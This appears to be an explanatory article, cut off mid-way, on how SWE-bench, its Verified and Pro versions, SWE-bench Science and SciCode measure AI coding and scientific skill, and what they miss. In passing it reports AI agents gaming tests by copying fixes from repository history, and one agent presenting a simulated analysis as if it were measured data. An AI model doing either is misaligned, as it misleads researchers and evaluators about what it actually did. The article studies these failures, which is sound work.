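# SWE-bench, SciCode and ScienceAgentBench: isolated tests of scientific skill and what they miss about whole research workflows

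## What a research project involves and what a benchmark fixes in advance

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Developers of language models use benchmarks to measure what their systems can do and to compare one system with another. In SWE-bench, a model repairs reported bugs in real software. In SciCode, it writes numerical routines for research problems, and in ScienceAgentBench, it analyses a prepared dataset. All three are isolated benchmarks, meaning that each tests one skill on tasks whose question, inputs and success criterion are fixed in advance. A workflow benchmark covers several dependent stages of research and grades the final result.

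People often cite high scores on benchmarks of isolated skills as evidence that AI systems can do science. The strength of that evidence depends on how much of a research project the benchmarks cover.

### One small project, stage by stage

*SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) divides laboratory analysis into eight stages, from a hypothesis and raw data through curation, analysis and modelling to a conclusion and its revision. For a project done entirely on a computer, a slightly different list is more useful: choosing a question, finding and inspecting data, cleaning it, choosing a method, writing and running code, checking the result, revising, and reporting truthfully. Real projects return to earlier stages more often than a list can show.

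Suppose a researcher at a drug company has a model that predicts from a molecule's structure whether it will damage the liver. The model was trained on ordinary drugs, but the company's chemists now work on targeted protein degraders, molecules that get the cell's own disposal machinery to destroy a disease-causing protein. The researcher wants to know whether the model still works on these molecules. This example is invented, but Peteani, Huynh and colleagues (2024) studied much the same question at Novartis in *Application of machine learning models for property prediction to targeted protein degraders*, using models that predict how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug rather than whether it is toxic.

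"Does it still work?" is too vague to answer. The researcher has to decide what the model is for, how wrong it may be before the chemists should stop using it, and which degraders to include. Degraders come as "glues", many of them about the size of ordinary drugs, and as much larger two-ended molecules called heterobifunctionals. On the five properties with the most data, Peteani and colleagues found that the models put fewer than 4% of glues in the wrong risk class, but up to 14.5% of heterobifunctionals. A single error rate for both types would have hidden this difference.

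The project then needs data, which are scarce for a new class of molecule. The Novartis group had measurements of twenty-five properties, but only fifteen had enough recent measurements to evaluate. Cleaning the data can also decide the result. In two kinds of assay, the group discarded measurements where the laboratory had recovered less than 60% of the compound. Duplicates are harder to find. *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting* (Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues, 2026) examined the top-ranked models on public leaderboards for drug properties. The developers of one model, MiniMol, had set out to remove every test molecule from its training data. The auditors repeated the removal by matching text descriptions of each structure, as the MiniMol paper describes. This missed the drug danazol, because one record gave its three-dimensional arrangement and the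 other left it out.

Choosing a method means choosing a comparison, and Peteani and colleagues made several decisions that the data did not determine. They trained on compounds registered up to the end of 2021 and tested on later ones, which imitates how chemists would use the model. Their baseline predicted the average value from the training data for every compound. They also set aside a middle band of predictions as inconclusive, since repeating the experiment could easily move such a compound into another class.

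Code that runs and scores well may still be wrong. Koleiev and colleagues found that two leaderboard entries, GradientBoost and XGBoost, contained a function call that reshuffled the whole dataset before tuning, which leaked test molecules into the data used to adjust the models. With the call corrected, GradientBoost fell from first place to third on its leaderboard and XGBoost from second to eighth.

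Even correct code can produce a misleading number. In the Novartis study, the model for lipophilicity (roughly, how readily a compound dissolves in fat) had the largest average error across all compounds, 0.33 on a logarithmic scale. The model for the gradual inactivation of one liver enzyme looks better, with an error of 0.27. A researcher would have to compare both models with the baseline to see that the enzyme model had learned very little. It beat the baseline by only 0.05, while the lipophilicity model beat it by 0.63.

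Checks like this send researchers back to earlier stages. Because heterobifunctionals gave the most trouble, Peteani and colleagues trained the models further on molecules of that kind. For permeability, the error rate in the high-risk class fell from 26.2% to 2.9% on the newest compounds, while the share of inconclusive predictions rose from 24% to 34%. Revision has a trap of its own, since every look at the test results is a chance to tune the model to them. Koleiev and colleagues did this on purpose with their own models, and one of them climbed from 13th to 1st on the leaderboard for the Ames test, a standard check for whether a compound causes mutations. (Some of these auditors work for Receptor.AI, a company with prediction models of its own, so they have an interest in their rivals' faults. The coding errors they describe are at least open to inspection.)

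The last step is to report the answer. A truthful report on the toxicity project might give the answer as "yes for glues, and for the larger molecules only after further training", and include how many versions the researcher tried and which molecules dropped out.

### Cutting out one stage

A benchmark maker could turn the coding stage of this project into a task. The solver would receive a table of 400 degraders, with the measured toxicity and the model's prediction for each. The solver would then write a function that returns the misclassification rate for glues and for heterobifunctionals, leaving out the middle band, and save it under a given name. A program would compare the function's output with the correct numbers.

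The agent has to write perhaps thirty lines of correct code, which takes real skill. But the task's maker has already chosen the question and the 400 rows, removed duplicates, split the data by date, decided how to handle the middle band and set the standard of success. The agent doesn't have to write a report either. Because the data is already split, the leak that inflated GradientBoost's score cannot happen here, and the task does not test whether the agent would have avoided it.

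The benchmark maker could instead test a different part of the project, for instance by supplying a messy table and checking only whether the duplicates are gone, or by asking an exam question about why one should split the data by date. These tasks are all packaged in much the same way. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical task folder as containing an instruction file, a settings file, an environment for the agent to work in, a reference solution and a test script.

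Workflow benchmarks also fix parts of the project in advance, but fewer of them. In one task that Zhang and colleagues print in full, an agent must explain why some ruthenium oxide catalysts last far longer than others. It receives 118 data files, chooses its own analyses, and then picks one of five explanations or declares the data too faulty to decide. The benchmark's makers chose the question, assembled the files and wrote the five explanations, including the one they expect as the answer. A scientist studying the same question in the laboratory would have to come up with possible explanations before choosing among them.

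### How scoring works

An *agent* is a language model that acts in a loop, using tools such as a command line, files and a code interpreter. On the degrader task, it might open the table, write a script, read the error message and try again. The *harness* is the software that gives the model tools, instructions and limits during a test. It can affect the score a great deal. In *SciWorkBench*, Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 37.59 points out of 100 in the Codex harness and 22.12 in Claude Code. A score therefore measures the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also notes.

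The *gold solution* is the reference answer or program that the benchmark's makers wrote or approved, in this case their own thirty lines. It shows that the task can be solved. *Hidden tests* decide whether the model's output passes, and the model never sees them. One might run the function on a second table with no glues in it to see whether it breaks. *Pass@1* is the share of tasks an agent solves with one attempt at each.

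Tests of this kind suit outputs with one right value. For open-ended work, benchmark makers write a *rubric*, a list of specific criteria that the grader scores separately. The rubric for the catalyst task has 100 points, of which 30 go to reconstructing particular numbers and only 5 to naming the expected explanation. The grader is often a *model judge*, a language model that grades another model's output. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, and removed the names of the competing models from what it read. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex also ranked first in their results, by 0.07 of a point. A judge could still favour work that resembles its own without seeing names, so a lead that small should probably count as a tie.

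A grader can mark a correct solution wrong (a *false rejection*) or mark a wrong or incomplete solution right (a *false acceptance*). Anthropic gives an example of false rejection from CORE-Bench, a test of rerunning the code behind published papers, where the grader penalised "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after researchers fixed this and other faults and made the harness less restrictive. An example of false acceptance would be a function that silently skips every molecule it cannot read, but passes because the hidden tests contain only readable ones. Both errors reduce what *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) calls outcome validity. The guide treats faults in the task's set-up separately, under task validity.

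A benchmark can become contaminated or saturated as it ages. *Contamination* is the presence of its problems or solutions in a model's training data. If the maker of the degrader task posted the gold solution on a public website, a later model might be trained on it and reproduce it, much as MiniMol's training data may have included danazol. *Saturation* is the point at which top scores are so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates models. If ten agents all solve between 97 and 99 of 100 tasks, their ranking is mostly noise.

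### Five questions to ask of any test

These terms describe how a test produces its score. The answers to five separate questions show how much of the research the agent did.

1. Who chose the problem?
2. Who divided it into steps?
3. Who supplied the data?
4. Who decided what counts as success?
5. Did anyone check that the agent's account of its work was true?

The benchmark's maker did all the work covered by the first four questions for the thirty-line coding task, while the scientists did that work in the Novartis study. For the catalyst task, the makers supplied the problem, the data and the scoring but left the agent to plan the analysis.

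A test that runs an agent's code can score the code without relying on what the agent writes about it, so the question about truthfulness is easy to overlook. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may say that it has booked the flight, but its success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. In research, the written account is a large part of the product, and there is often no database to check it against. Zhang and colleagues describe a failure in which an agent had to measure proteins from mass-spectrometry recordings, found that the raw recordings were missing, and built a simulated analysis out of other tables. A reader who saw only the resulting figures could easily take them for measurements.

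*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites work showing that model judges detect such "false success" unreliably, and proposes comparing the agent's claim with an independent re-grading of the result. That requires records that developers of research agents do not always release. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 24 systems that carry out some or all of the research process and found that 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces that an outsider would need to reproduce a run.

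### From the parts to the whole

It is disputed whether an agent that passes tests of the parts of a research project can do the whole project. Much of the field assumes so without comment; *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the term construct validity for the degree to which a benchmark's score is evidence for claims about the ability it stands for. The two parts of construct validity that matter most here are content validity, which is whether the tasks cover every important aspect of the ability, and predictive validity, which is whether the score forecasts later performance. The paper's team of 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world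 tasks and only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity.

The same review also offers some support for isolated tests. It recommends measuring each component of an ability separately, because a single combined score is hard to interpret. An agent that cannot compute a misclassification rate will not finish the toxicity project, and a thirty-line task reveals that inability with little effort. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which itself tests longer stretches of research, acknowledges that single-stage benchmarks give valuable insight into specific competencies, but notes that they do not test whether an agent can join the stages together.

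The disagreement is about whether good scores on the tested stages imply that an agent can also handle the untested ones and combine them all. Someone who accepts this inference may think that picking a sound data split or noticing a suspicious baseline draws on the same general ability as writing the code, so a high score on one predicts competence at the other. Someone who rejects it may think these are separate skills, or that modest error rates compound when each stage depends on earlier ones. Even very high scores on the parts are compatible with both views. Deciding between them requires agents that have attempted both the parts and the whole, and a grader who knows what a sound result would look like.

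## SWE-bench: repairing reported bugs in software

Companies launching new models have for about two years used a human-checked version of SWE-bench as the standard measure of progress in AI coding, as Ganhotra notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026). Most of the tasks have nothing to do with science, but some involve scientific software, such as Astropy (astronomy) and SymPy (symbolic mathematics), and nearly every computational project involves repairing code.

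### How a bug report becomes a task

Developers of open-source software keep each project's code in a *repository* (a folder with a record of every past change), usually on the website GitHub. A user who finds a fault files an *issue* describing it. Someone with a fix submits a *pull request*, which proposes edits and often adds tests to show that the edits work. Maintainers review the pull request and, if satisfied, merge it into the code.

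Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the *SWE-bench* benchmark from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python repositories. They kept the pull requests that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each fix, and removed any pull request that did not turn at least one failing test into a passing one, or that would not install or run. This left 2,294 tasks.

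One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. A user had reported that Django accepted usernames ending in a line break. The rule for valid names ended in the symbol `$`, which also allows a final line break, and the human fix replaced it with `\Z` in two places. A model receives the text of the issue and the repository from before the fix. It must return a *patch*, a file listing its edits. The human fix is the reference solution, called the *gold patch*.

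The grader applies the model's patch and runs two sets of hidden tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. For the username task, such a test might submit a name ending in a line break and check that it is rejected. The pass-to-pass tests passed before the fix and must still pass after it, which catches a patch that breaks something else. The model solves the task only if every test in both sets passes. A typical task has about 50 pass-to-pass tests, but in 60% of tasks only one fail-to-pass test checks whether the bug is fixed.

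In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. The set-up held it back somewhat, because a keyword search picked the files and the model wrote its patch in one go instead of working as an agent. At one setting, the search missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks. Claude 2 solved 4.8% when Jimenez and colleagues gave it the files that the human fix had edited, and 5.9% when they also cut most of the irrelevant code from those files. Finding the code to change was therefore part of the difficulty, but clearly not most of it.

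The answers to the previous section's five questions are mixed for SWE-bench. Users and maintainers chose the problem, the repository supplies the material, and the tests in the human-written pull request define success. The agent divides up its own work, since nobody tells it which files to open or in what order to proceed. The grader tests only the patch, so nobody checks the agent's account of its work.

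SWE-bench differs from research most in the choice of problem, because faults in research often come without a report. The leaked test molecules in the drug-property leaderboards caused no error message and improved the score, so somebody had to suspect a leak before looking for one.

### SWE-bench Verified

An automatic filter cannot determine whether an issue contains enough information to solve the task, so OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three people reviewing each. They screened out vague descriptions, tests that demanded too specific a solution, and set-ups in which tests could fail for unrelated reasons. OpenAI released the remaining 500 tasks in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that the company wanted better tasks for safety reasons, because it uses such tests to judge how dangerous its models might be,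 and a faulty test can make a model look less capable than it is.

Most of the 500 tasks are small. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that the reviewers expected an experienced engineer to need under 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks, between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%, and more than four hours for only three tasks. These estimates may be too low. When the evaluation organisation METR timed engineers on four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Nearly half of the benchmark's tasks come from Django, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

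The selection process explains much of this. A pull request that resolves one issue and comes with its own tests is likely to be a small, self-contained repair, and reviewers remove unclear issues, which an engineer would have to clarify by asking questions. Brand and Denain still defend the benchmark as much more realistic than tests made of short programming puzzles. They think scores near the maximum would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects on their own. Even that limited ability would be useful to a scientist whose analysis package has a bug.

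Brand and Denain also estimated how many of the tasks were faulty. They inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five systems at the time could solve, and judged 14 invalid. From this they inferred an error rate of 5% to 10% for the whole benchmark.

### Tests that reject correct repairs

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, which OpenAI published in February 2026, reports that 59.4% of these tasks had material flaws in their tests or descriptions.

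OpenAI chose to audit tasks that were hard for a strong model, and flawed tasks are more common among those, so the 59.4% does not generalize to the whole benchmark. It represents 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500. That is a minimum, because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks, and it is already well above Brand and Denain's upper estimate of 10%.

The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was what OpenAI calls a narrow test, which requires a detail of the human fix that isn't in the issue. One example comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code for mistakes. It includes pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user asked for pyreverse to read type hints, notes in the code such as `a: str`, which means that `a` should hold text. The programmer who made the change put part of the work into a new function named `get_annotation`.

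The hidden test file begins by importing `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. Suppose a model writes code that reads type hints correctly but calls its function `read_hint`. Python stops with an import error before it runs any tests of what the code does, and the model fails the task. It could have passed only by guessing the name or remembering it.

In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests were too wide, checking for behaviour that the description left out. One pull request to SymPy fixed three issues with `nthroot_mod`, a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic (arithmetic on remainders). The benchmark's description came from only one of them, which reported that the function missed the root zero in certain cases. Models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% of the audited tasks had various other problems.

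SWE-bench judges every solution with tests written by people who already knew the fix and were checking one specific change. Such tests can require a particular function name. In ordinary software work this wouldn't matter much, because a maintainer who wanted that name would ask for it in review and the contributor would quickly change it.

### Fixes that models remember

While investigating the flawed tests, which lower scores, OpenAI also found signs of contamination, which can raise them. Its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, from Django, the tests required a new setting, `edit_only`, which was not explicitly requested in the issue. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a comment that Django had perhaps added such a setting around version 4.1 or 4.2, which came after the code the model was given.

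OpenAI then searched for memorised tasks systematically. It gave GPT-5 the description, gold patch and tests for each task, and 15 turns to try to get the same details from three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. All three could reproduce some of the material. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the ID of the username task, returned the core of the issue text and the patch, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a four-line change to Astropy, with the programmer's comment above it word for word. GPT-5's questions could have revealed the answers, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaks, and people then reviewed the examples it published.

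These transcripts are convincing evidence that each model had seen some of the tasks in training, but they do not show how many tasks each model remembered or how much of its score came from memory. They therefore do not fully support OpenAI's conclusion that better scores on Verified no longer reflect meaningful improvement in real software work. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because, as Ganhotra complains, OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks.

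Anthropic has disputed that memorisation explains its models' gains. In a footnote quoted in *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, the company acknowledged that its own checks had flagged some problems as possibly memorised, but said that Claude Opus 4.7 kept its lead over Opus 4.6 when those problems were left out. This is the right comparison, but Anthropic did not say which problems it had flagged, so readers cannot check the result. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues looked for contamination by comparing results on older and newer tasks, and found little difference for most models. But those models solved so few tasks that the comparison could not have revealed much.

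Scores on Verified kept rising after OpenAI stopped reporting them. In June 2026 a table compiled by R&D World (2026) from the companies' own documents gave 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5, 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. These scores are odd given the audit. Mythos 5 failed about 22 of the 500 tasks, so even if all its failures were among the 82 flawed tasks, it passed around 60 that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve. It may have memorized the fixes, it may have become better at predicting what a project's programmers would have done from the conventions in the surrounding code, or the reviewers may have been too quick to call a task impossible. The score alone does not distinguish between these explanations, and only the second would be a skill that carries over to unfamiliar software.

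### SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI had also tested it for contamination and found fewer and milder cases, and no model could reproduce a complete gold patch from memory.

OpenAI withdrew the recommendation five months later, in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

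In the audit, an automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision. OpenAI counted 200 broken tasks this way, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 as broken, or 34.1%.

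As in Verified, some tests required unstated details and some descriptions omitted requirements. Other descriptions pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Some tests also checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the review by AI agents put it at 4.1%. Weak tests are harder to notice than overly strict ones, because a wrongly accepted solution looks like a success and leaves no failure to investigate.

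OpenAI had a stake in the benchmark's standing, since its GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on Pro in the June table, far behind Mythos 5 at 80.3%. But an unrelated audit of the full set, described in the LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reached a similar conclusion. It classed 15% to 24% of tasks as unsolvable, counting those that were ambiguous or had overly narrow tests. Excluding tasks with weak tests lowers OpenAI's two counts to between 23% and 25%, so the audits' results are closer than their headline figures suggest.

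Some agents could also find Pro's answers during the test, because the later fix may be in a repository's stored history or on the web. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings after it caught models copying fixes from the history. The software company Hyrax (2026) summarises an experiment by the coding-tool maker Cursor. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% on Pro with the history and the web available, and 73.0% after Cursor closed off the history and restricted web access. Anthropic's own figure for the same model was 69.2%.

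Looking up a fix can be legitimate, since a sensible programmer checks whether someone has already solved the problem. But a score obtained this way mostly measures search, and it is weak evidence of the ability to solve a research problem whose answer nobody has published.

By late 2026 developers were comparing their models on newer tests. The launch table in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (November 2026) reports results for eight models on five coding benchmarks, none of which is SWE-bench Verified or SWE-bench Pro.

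### Whether maintainers would accept the repairs

Even perfect tests would not check everything people want from a repair. In March 2026 METR published a study of how often project maintainers would accept patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's repositories: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one from Sphinx, which produces documentation, and one from pytest, a testing tool. Together these repositories account for 95 of the 500 tasks.

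The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They worked in GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them which patches came from AI. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a reason. METR told them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had asked the agents to write any, so the standard for tests was lower than usual.

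A strict reviewer could make any set of patches look bad. To adjust for this, METR also had the maintainers review 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate, half that of the human patches, would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automatic tests, meaning maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. Without the adjustment, the gap was about 35 points.

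Maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons. Some patches had poor code quality, for instance because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Others fixed the issue but broke something elsewhere. The most serious ones did not properly fix the issue, although they had passed every test. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core faults in the patches that passed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than the Anthropic models.

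Some of these reasons matter more for research than others. A scientist who needs a script for a single analysis may not care whether it follows scikit-learn's house style. A patch that passes its tests without solving the problem is much worse, because it could put a wrong number into a paper.

METR does not claim to have found a limit on what the models can do, because the agents had one attempt and no chance to revise, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and tries again. Better instructions might also have removed many of the complaints about quality. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones might do better. All the patches came from one harness, and the maintainers lacked the automatic checks that usually run alongside a review. METR also found signs that maintainers' acceptance was rising about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. It considers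 this evidence weak, since the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when it looked only at the leading model of each period.

OpenAI's audit calls one of the study's assumptions into question. METR counted every patch that failed the automatic tests as one that maintainers would reject, but OpenAI had just found dozens of tasks whose tests reject correct work. When METR checked this assumption, maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one of them. Correcting for that rate barely changed the results. The sample was small and not random, so the true gap may be a little narrower than 24 points. It probably wouldn't disappear, because the rejections among patches that passed are unaffected.

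Some newer benchmarks try to build the maintainer's judgement into the grader. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes 100 tasks written by practising engineers for 87 open-source projects. The tasks are much larger than those in Verified, with a median of 471 changed lines in the reference solution. Each grader gives partial credit but includes mandatory conditions based on what a maintainer would refuse to merge. For nearly half of the tasks, the makers also checked directly for false rejection and false acceptance by testing the grader on patches that were correct but different, lazy, or designed to fool it. In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, too close to separate statistically. Pigott selected the tasks to be hard for current models, so these averages do not represent success rates on everyday work.

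### Scientific software

*SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to the programs that scientists use. The benchmark, published in August 2026, has 119 tasks from 98 repositories in 20 fields. Chemistry has the most tasks, with 24, while six fields have only one each, so the results are very weak evidence about any one of those six fields.

A bug in this kind of software can produce a wrong scientific result without any sign of trouble. One task concerns bedtools2, a program for comparing stretches of a genome. Sequencing machines read short pieces of genetic material, and a single read may match the genome in several separate blocks. Suppose a biologist wants every read that overlaps a gene by at least 50%, and one read has two blocks within the gene, each covering 30% of the read's length. The program should add the blocks, get 60%, and keep the read.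 If it tests each block separately, neither reaches 50%, so it drops the read and gives the biologist a list that looks normal but is missing data.

The benchmark has three types of task. In 52 issue-driven tasks, the agent repairs a known historical bug. In 49 expert-exploratory tasks, it gets a scientific scenario with a suspicious result, such as a biased measurement, and must work out the cause. In 18 engineering-integration tasks, it must connect several parts of a program that do not yet work together. Xu and colleagues removed each repository's history and later release notes, which prevents agents from copying fixes the way they had on Pro.

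On the five questions, the exploratory tasks leave a little more to the agent than the original SWE-bench does, because the agent has to diagnose a problem that nobody has explained. But the benchmark's makers noticed the anomaly, supplied a script that reproduces it and decided what would count as a repair. As in the original SWE-bench, nobody checks the agent's account of its work.

Agents can see one set of tests while they work. A second, hidden set checks whether the repair works in general by varying conditions such as the scale of the data or the order of the coordinates. The results for five of the eight agents were as follows.

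| Model and harness | Average score on visible tests | Average score on hidden tests | Tasks with every hidden test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 96.64% | 75.11% | 47.90% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Code | 100.00% | 73.16% | 42.02% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 98.32% | 75.57% | 40.34% |
| Kimi K3, Kimi Code | 98.32% | 66.34% | 35.29% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, Codex | 96.64% | 51.79% | 14.29% |

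The visible tests barely distinguish these agents. Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3.5 both average 96.64% on them, yet Opus 5 fully solved more than three times as many tasks. Comparing that average with Opus 5's 47.90% solve rate exaggerates the difference between the visible and hidden tests, because a task counts as solved only if every hidden test passes. Its hidden-test average of 75.11% is a fairer comparison. The drop is still large, and it is worrying for research, where a scientist usually has only visible tests, the checks that somebody thought to run.

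All eight agents did better on the exploratory tasks than on the issue-driven ones, and Opus 5 did so by a wide margin, 65% to 38%. This suggests that the amount of freedom a task gives an agent is a poor guide to its difficulty. It doesn't show that agents find diagnosis easier than repair, because the two groups involve different programs and different faults.

Xu and colleagues sorted the failed attempts into four patterns. In the first, the agent misunderstood the science or used the wrong mathematical definition, as a programmer might who didn't know that the blocks of a read belong together. In the second, it fixed the visible symptom without tracing the cause. In the third, the repair was correct in one place but incomplete elsewhere. This is a risk in a task on Osprey, a program for analysing magnetic resonance measurements, because a correction has to reach every path by which the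 data can enter. In the fourth, the repair worked for the case the agent was working on but not for other cases governed by the same principle. In a chemistry task, for instance, the calculated symmetry of a molecular structure must stay the same when its atoms are renumbered.

For Opus 5, 24 failures came from scientific misunderstanding, 21 from incomplete repairs, 11 from failure to generalise and only 2 from treating the symptom. Another 4 attempts did not finish. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures were spread more evenly across the four patterns, with 13 to 21 in each.

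Explaining the science to an agent does not always help, even though misunderstanding it is a common cause of failure. Xu and colleagues tested this on 91 tasks from which they could remove the scientific guidance, such as equations, expected properties and expert diagnoses, while leaving the code and the reported symptoms in place. DeepSeek-V4-flash, a weaker model, fully solved 23.08% of the tasks with the guidance and 16.48% without it. GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved fewer tasks with the guidance (31.87%) than without it (36.26%), although its average score on the hidden tests was very slightly higher with the guidance. After inspecting individual cases, they suggest that guidance can supply facts missing from the code, but can also lead an agent to settle on the explanation it is given and stop checking.

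That is plausible, but the numbers are too small to establish it, and Xu and colleagues do not claim statistical significance. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 8 tasks only with the guidance and 12 only without it. Twenty tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about half the time. DeepSeek-V4-flash's split of 9 tasks against 3 is more suggestive, but chance would produce one at least as uneven about 15% of the time.

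## SciCode: writing numerical code for research problems

SciCode tests writing scientific code from a description of the science, rather than repairing existing code. Scientists turned scripts from their own research into its 80 graded problems (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024).

### From a working script to a graded problem

Many of the scripts had contributed to published papers, but few were public, because researchers seldom tidy up or release code they wrote for themselves. Models in 2024 were therefore unlikely to have been trained on them, which made them good test material. The contributors chose the parts of research coding that depend most on scientific knowledge, rather than routine tasks such as fitting curves and drawing plots. These parts were numerical methods, simulations, and calculations that convert raw measurements into physical quantities. Of the 80 problems, 37 are from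 physics, 8 from chemistry and 8 from biology.

The scientists split the main problems into steps, for a total of 338 subproblems. A typical problem has three and the longest has fifteen. For each subproblem, the model must write one Python function. It receives a description of the task and a function header that gives the function's name and inputs and describes its output. Many subproblems also have optional background text on the relevant theory and equations. The scientists wrote a gold solution for every step, using common packages such as NumPy and SciPy. They set aside 15 main problems for development and kept 65 for testing.

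Numerical tests run the model's function on chosen inputs and compare its output with the gold solution's. Domain tests compare the result with established science. One problem, for example, simulates the Ising model, which represents a magnet as a grid of spins that each point up or down. Neighbouring spins have less energy when they match, so most of them line up at low temperatures, and this order disappears above a critical temperature. On a large square grid, the transition happens at kT/J ≈ 2.269, where T is the temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and J is the coupling strength between neighbours. A simulation that puts the transition at kT/J = 3 is therefore wrong.

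Each problem went through three rounds of review. First, at least two scientists from the same field checked the question, the code and the domain tests. A scientist from another field then checked that the description contained everything a solver would need, such as physical constants. Finally, GPT-4 attempted the problem, and the scientists used its attempts to remove ambiguities and tighten tests that accepted wrong code.

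### One problem in three steps

Tian and colleagues print one problem in full. It concerns Duncan Haldane's 1988 model of electrons hopping between the sites of a honeycomb lattice. Depending on the model's settings, the material is either an ordinary insulator or one that carries current along its edges. An integer called the Chern number is 0 for the ordinary insulator and 1 or −1 for the other. The problem is to map the Chern number as two settings vary: m/t₂, the energy difference between the two types of site relative to the strength of longer hops, and φ, a phase that electrons pick up on those hops.

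In the first step, the model writes a function that returns the Hamiltonian, a 2×2 matrix that determines the energies of an electron with a given wavevector **k**. The background text gives the whole formula. The term that matters most for the map is

d₃ = m − 2t₂ sin φ · Σ sin(**k**·**b**ᵢ),

where the sum runs over three vectors **b**ᵢ that connect a site to its second-nearest neighbours.

The second step computes the Chern number for one pair of settings, using a published method given in the background text. The program divides the space of wavevectors into small squares and finds the electron's quantum state at each corner. For each square, it multiplies the overlaps between the states at neighbouring corners, going once round, and takes the logarithm of the product, which gives the phase gained. The sum of these logarithms over all the squares, divided by 2πi, is very close to an integer.

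The third step repeats this for N values of m/t₂ between −6 and 6 and N values of φ between −π and π, and returns an N×N grid of Chern numbers. In Haldane's theory, the Chern number is non-zero where |m/t₂| < 3√3 |sin φ|, which gives two lobes that just fit inside the grid. The domain tests check that the number is 1 for positive φ and −1 for negative φ when m is zero. They also compare maps for three strengths of the shorter hops, which should not affect the result.

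With the background text, the first step is close to copying a formula, the second is implementing the method the text describes, and the third is a double loop. Without it, the model has to supply both Haldane's Hamiltonian and a method for computing a Chern number on a grid.

### Settings that change the score

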